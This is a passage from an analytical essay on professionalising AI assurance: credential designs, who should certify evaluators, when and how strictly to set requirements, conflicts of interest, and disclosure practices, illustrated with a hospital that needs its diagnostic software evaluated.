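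No founding member mainly represents hospitals or other buyers. Buyers may have a say through an industry advisory group, which will include both companies that build assurance tools and organisations that use AI on a large scale, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026).

BCS lists five workstreams, each with something to deliver in the first year.

| Workstream | What it should deliver |
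|---|---|
| Skills and competencies | A competency framework for AI assurance professionals |
| Code of ethics and registration | A voluntary code and a process for registering people |
| Information access | Requirements for the information evaluators need |
| Data standards | Advice on which standards to adopt and how to fit the British framework with those of other countries |
| Building the profession | Advice on growth and on the path to formal recognition |

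The competency framework could help people who don't qualify for existing credentials. For example, a machine-learning engineer who can't earn ISACA's AAIA because she has no audit or accountancy qualification might be able to enter the profession through her experience of testing medical software. The consortium has to consider entry routes from data science and cybersecurity as well as internal audit.

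The code will cover behaviour, independence and accountability. It is voluntary, so an evaluator who refuses to sign it can keep working. BCS expects that a professional register will probably show who follows the code. A list of people who have promised to follow a code would be much weaker evidence of skill than the skills-based registration in the government's roadmap, but a hospital manager might not notice the difference, especially if the list had government backing. BCS could prevent this confusion by stating beside each name what the person had to prove, or by opening the register only once it can test people against the competency framework.

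The work on information access could help when a supplier refuses to show an evaluator its training data. An agreed list of what each kind of evaluation requires would make the refusal harder to defend, and the hospital could use the list to decide what to demand in its supplier contract.

According to techUK's *One year on* (2026), the code, the framework and the information map were still under way in September 2026, when techUK invited practitioners to test the emerging framework against their own experience. The consortium has until about June 2027 to finish its first year's work. It also has to advise on whether the profession should use certification or registration, so the hospital would still have no qualified evaluator to hire even if all the first-year documents were complete.

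### Three other designs

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a credential scheme for people who audit the companies that build the most advanced AI. All auditors would first earn a basic credential in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, then add endorsements in specialisms such as cybersecurity, biosecurity or capability evaluation (finding out what a model can do). An auditor with only the cybersecurity endorsement could test whether a model helps hackers, but would leave questions about dangerous viruses to a colleague with the biosecurity endorsement.

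People without the credential could still do limited jobs on an audit, such as technical analysis. This would let beginners gain the experience they need to qualify. Firms could earn accreditation based on their certified staff and quality management systems. Governments might require accreditation when they buy AI services.

Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that inspects the auditors of American public companies. It could give a second auditor the same access as the first and check whether the two reach the same conclusion. It could also fine bad auditors or withdraw their credentials, so they would have more to fear than under a voluntary code.

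Kalkar and colleagues want a credential called "Certified Evaluation Professional". Holders would have to renew it periodically, and it could have specialised versions for particular sectors or regions. An accreditation body would have to approve the organisation that awards the credential. An IVO could keep its official status only if its staff held current certificates, and the common fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose would pay only for work by evaluators certified in the relevant area.

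The certificate would then be almost a licence to practise, so a mistaken rejection could cost a good evaluator much of their income. The rule also can't take effect until somebody develops the criteria and institutions to certify evaluators, so Kalkar and colleagues would introduce the scheme in stages. At first, the body that designates IVOs would check what it can already verify, such as technical expertise, sector knowledge and written quality-control procedures. It would add tougher requirements as researchers established which methods work.

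Groves and colleagues recommend separate certification tracks. One of their interviewees suggested tracks in technical testing, risk management and law. Another wanted two levels, for newcomers and experienced evaluators. Similarly, many privacy professionals already start with a general certificate, and those who work with medical records can add one in healthcare privacy.

With separate tracks, a hospital could hire a tester who knows medicine without requiring her to be a lawyer. But three tracks, five sectors and two levels would make 30 certificates. If 600 candidates a year were spread evenly across them, each examination would have only 20 candidates, too few to show that its results were reliable. IAPP already has this difficulty with its smallest privacy credentials. A certifier could reduce the problem by giving all candidates the same core examination and assessing specialisms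 through practical work.

| | UK consortium | Brundage and colleagues | Kalkar and colleagues | Groves and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | All AI assurance, probably starting with audit | Audits of the most advanced AI developers | Evaluation of AI models and of products in use | All AI assurance |
| What a person would obtain | Probably a place on a register, with certification possible later | A basic credential and specialist endorsements | A professional title, with versions for sectors or regions | Certificates in separate tracks |
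| Who would award it | Undecided | A programme set up by the AI evaluation field | An accredited certification body | The government, or organisations it accredits |
| Help for newcomers | Routes in from related professions | Limited roles on audits | Training grants from the common fund | Possibly an entry-level certificate |

### Who should do the certifying

When Groves and colleagues asked who should certify evaluators, many interviewees named their own organisation. These organisations may have the expertise, but a certifier also collects fees and can define good work to suit its own methods. The interviewees generally agreed that a government or a national accreditation scheme should support whichever body certifies evaluators. Groves and colleagues warn that without a trusted body, companies could take control of certification for their own benefit.

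One interviewee wanted UKAS to set the rules. UKAS would bring independence and long experience, but someone who understands AI evaluation would first have to write the requirements for it to check compliance against.

In Britain, that task falls to the consortium, whose members have their own interests. BCS already offers a certificate in building AI ethically, and its chief executive hopes that AI assurance professionals will eventually hold "world-class registrations and certifications". If BCS ran the register, it could gain members and fees from a framework it had helped to write. BSI sells AI testing and certification, and UKAS could later accredit certifiers against requirements it had helped to draft. None of this proves that the framework will be biased, and a good one would be hard to write without these organisations. But the consortium could reassure outsiders by publishing the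 objections it receives and letting any competent certifier use the framework.

Kalkar and colleagues propose a general rule that those who set standards should not apply them. Applied strictly to certification, this rule would make BCS choose between writing the framework and certifying people against it. Their design is less strict, because the certification body would both set competence requirements and decide who meets them. They rely on an accreditor to oversee that body, though the accreditor might not check whether the scheme's requirements are strict enough.

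Another choice is between one certifier and several. If several compete, weak candidates can look for the easiest examination. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from RTAU, a British government unit that promotes responsible technology, warns that such a "race to the bottom" also damages trust in good certificates. RTAU suggests handling complaints properly and removing certifiers that perform badly. With a single certifier, candidates could not seek an easier examination elsewhere, but the government would find it hard to remove that certifier. Several certifiers could instead share one examination and compete on price and service, though someone independent would still have to set it.

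An evaluator who works in Britain, Colorado and Germany may not want to earn a separate certificate for each. Groves and colleagues suggest that countries could recognise one another's certificates, as they already do in some professions. A lenient certifier in one country could then let weak evaluators into all of them.

### Setting requirements now or later

Some of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed would accept imperfect standards now because they give the field a shared direction. Others feared that bad standards would turn evaluation into a formality and damage the reputation of a profession that had barely begun.

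Both sides pointed to a New York City law that requires independent bias audits of hiring software. Auditors must calculate the impact ratio, which is the rate at which the software selects members of one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. Software that chose applicants at random would score close to 1, which is nearly perfect, but it would be useless for finding good employees. Critics therefore consider the law a poor check on the software. Supporters reply that the law has made audits a more normal part of business, and that lawmakers can improve it later.

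A certificate for people could have the same fault. One interviewee estimated that methods for evaluating AI agents are "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative systems. If that rough figure is anywhere near right, someone who qualified by testing chatbots would still have to learn most of the methods needed to test an agent.

The research literature also suggests that methods are unsettled. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews 58 documents, from 4,259 screened, about auditing how an AI system's parts work together and with their surroundings. About two-thirds proposed or described a way of auditing instead of applying an existing one, and the proposals included more than 28 different approaches. A certifier would have trouble choosing which of them every evaluator should know.

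Davis and colleagues searched for documents in November 2024 and looked only at this type of audit, so their review can't show how most firms evaluate AI today. But the hospital needs this type, because a diagnostic model that is accurate in a laboratory might be dangerous on a ward if the patient-record system sends it the wrong ages. Davis and colleagues compare such failures to the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which 346 people died. Boeing had changed control software without adequate review, and the pilots were not trained to handle the resulting errors. Aviation safety rules require outside auditors to check how an aircraft's parts work together, using an agreed standard.

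AI evaluators more often examine the model alone. Davis and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI applied to the model and only 3% to the whole system. If examiners based a certificate on the most common measures, the hospital could hire a certified evaluator who had never learned to look for the fault in its records.

Waiting also has risks. Companies already sell AI audit certificates, and Illinois will require audits of the largest developers from 2028. If no serious credential exists by then, developers and clients may settle on a weak one that is hard to replace.

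An easy first examination can weaken a certification for years after a hard one replaces it. Suppose, for example, that 2,000 people a year pass an easy examination for three years. The certifier then introduces a hard one, which 500 people a year pass, but lets existing holders renew through continuing education. Two years later, 6,000 of the 7,000 holders, or 86%, have passed only the easy examination. If the profession elects its own leaders, those holders can also vote against any proposal to test them again.

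The certifier could avoid this by issuing certificates that expire after two years and requiring holders to pass the current examination to renew them. Every holder would then have passed the hard version within two years of its introduction. Experienced evaluators would dislike the extra work, but they would have agreed to it when they first applied.

An evaluator should not audit a system she helped to build, and should say what she was unable to examine. These rules apply whatever methods she uses, so the consortium has good reason to write its code of ethics first. Basic statistics will also be useful whatever the method. Brundage and colleagues similarly want the goals of an audit to stay the same while the methods change. A certifier could test candidates on ethics and basic statistics now and add specialist methods when there is evidence that they work.

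### How high to set the bar

RTAU looked at certification in fields such as aerospace, nuclear safety and sustainability. It concluded that requirements for certifiers of AI should be strict enough to ensure quality, impartiality and competence, but not so strict that they keep out new firms with better methods. This is sensible advice, but it gives no way to tell how strict the requirements should be.

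Certification requirements for evaluators could depend partly on how much harm the system being tested could do. Kalkar and colleagues observe that the same AI model might screen job applicants or draft emails, and that only the first use may need an independent evaluation. Likewise, someone who tests diagnostic software should have to prove more than someone who tests a tool for writing newsletters. A single certificate for both would be either too easy to get for the first job or needlessly hard for the second.

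The kind of proof required of evaluators also affects who can enter the profession. One interviewee complained to Groves and colleagues that the audit requirements in the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, were so demanding that the largest accounting and consulting firms had captured most of the work. Kalkar and colleagues would let a small evaluator use detailed written procedures and declarations of interest to show that it controls quality, where a large firm might have a compliance department. This would make applying cheaper without lowering the standard of the evaluation itself.

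Tiered credentials, such as those Brundage and colleagues propose, set a lower bar for entry and a higher one for specialist work. But clients may not check which tier an evaluator holds. A beginner with the first tier could truthfully advertise herself as a certified AI auditor, and a hospital might assume that she could test its software. Groves and colleagues worry that evaluators may also overestimate their own competence, and approve a medical or financial system because they don't know the dangers specific to that sector. Putting the tier and specialism in the title would help, since "certified in AI audit, foundation level" is harder to misunderstand.

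### Finding impartial experts in a small field

A certification scheme needs experts to write examinations, inspect evaluators' work and hear appeals. Kalkar and colleagues say that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of leading AI companies and the evaluators those companies hire. Many of these people know one another and hold similar views about which risks matter. Even a panel with no financial interests could therefore overlook a danger because its members learned to think about AI in the same way.

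Suppose 60 people can judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, but half of them have worked for its developer or own shares in it. If eight of the remaining 30 carry out an audit, six set and mark examinations, six inspect finished audits and four hear appeals, the scheme has used 24 of them before anyone audits a second developer. Kalkar and colleagues would keep many of these functions in separate bodies to protect their independence, but each new body would have to find its experts in the same small group.

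The proposals differ on how strict to be about shares. Kalkar and colleagues favour excluding anyone who owns shares, or whose immediate family owns shares, in the company being evaluated. Brundage and colleagues would ban only the lead auditor from owning shares and let other team members disclose their holdings instead. They argue that so many experts own shares in AI companies that a complete ban could leave too few auditors. Former employees may also be unable to sell quickly, because many of these companies are not publicly traded. The looser rule makes better use of scarce expertise, but a specialist with valuable shares could still influence the part of the audit that nobody else on the team understands.

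Firms face a similar problem with income. In other industries, a common test of independence is whether one client provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. There are few frontier developers, and an evaluator with six equally large clients would get almost 17% of its fees from each, which is over both limits. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI might need a higher limit, or that evaluators could also serve ordinary companies.

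They would also recruit from universities, where many researchers have the technical skills to help with audits. Academics would need training in audit work, and those who hope for a job at an AI company would have a conflict of interest too. But they would make the pool larger and probably more varied. Former employees of a developer could work on narrow technical questions while someone else led the audit.

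The shortage should be less severe for the hospital. Testing diagnostic software requires statisticians, doctors and people who understand medical devices, few of whom have worked for a frontier AI developer. About a third of the documents that Davis and colleagues reviewed concerned healthcare, more than any other sector. Impartial examiners might therefore be easier to find if the profession began with medical AI rather than the most advanced models, although governments are keenest to have those models audited.

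### Disclosure as an alternative

Evaluators can tell clients more about themselves before evaluation becomes a recognised profession. *Audit Cards*, a 2025 paper, proposes disclosing who conducted each evaluation and what expertise they had. According to Brundage and colleagues, the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard covers the evaluator's identity, conflicts of interest, the scope of the evaluation, and limits on access and publication. Some developers currently don't disclose who evaluated their models.

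For the hospital's software, such a statement might read: "Two software testers and a statistician spent three weeks on this evaluation. No doctor took part. The supplier withheld its training data and paid for the work." A manager with no technical knowledge could see from this that the team lacked a doctor, which the certificate on David's office wall would not show.

Disclosure is also inexpensive and doesn't require experts to agree on the best method. It lets newcomers compete by describing good work, and it doesn't give one organisation the power to decide who belongs in the field. Brundage and colleagues would also have the lead auditor sign the findings, a practice they say has improved financial audits.

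But the hospital still has to interpret what the evaluator discloses. "Five years' experience of red teaming" could mean five years of careful work or five years of running the same public test. An evaluator can also exaggerate, and few clients will check. Some details have to stay confidential for security reasons. Disclosure is therefore most useful to readers who already know the field, such as an insurer or another evaluator, and the hospital benefits mainly if one of them shares its assessment.

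A register would make the statements easier to check. If David's firm named everyone who worked on the evaluation, the hospital could look up what each person was certified to do. It might find that the medical AI specialist in the firm's brochure did not help test the software.
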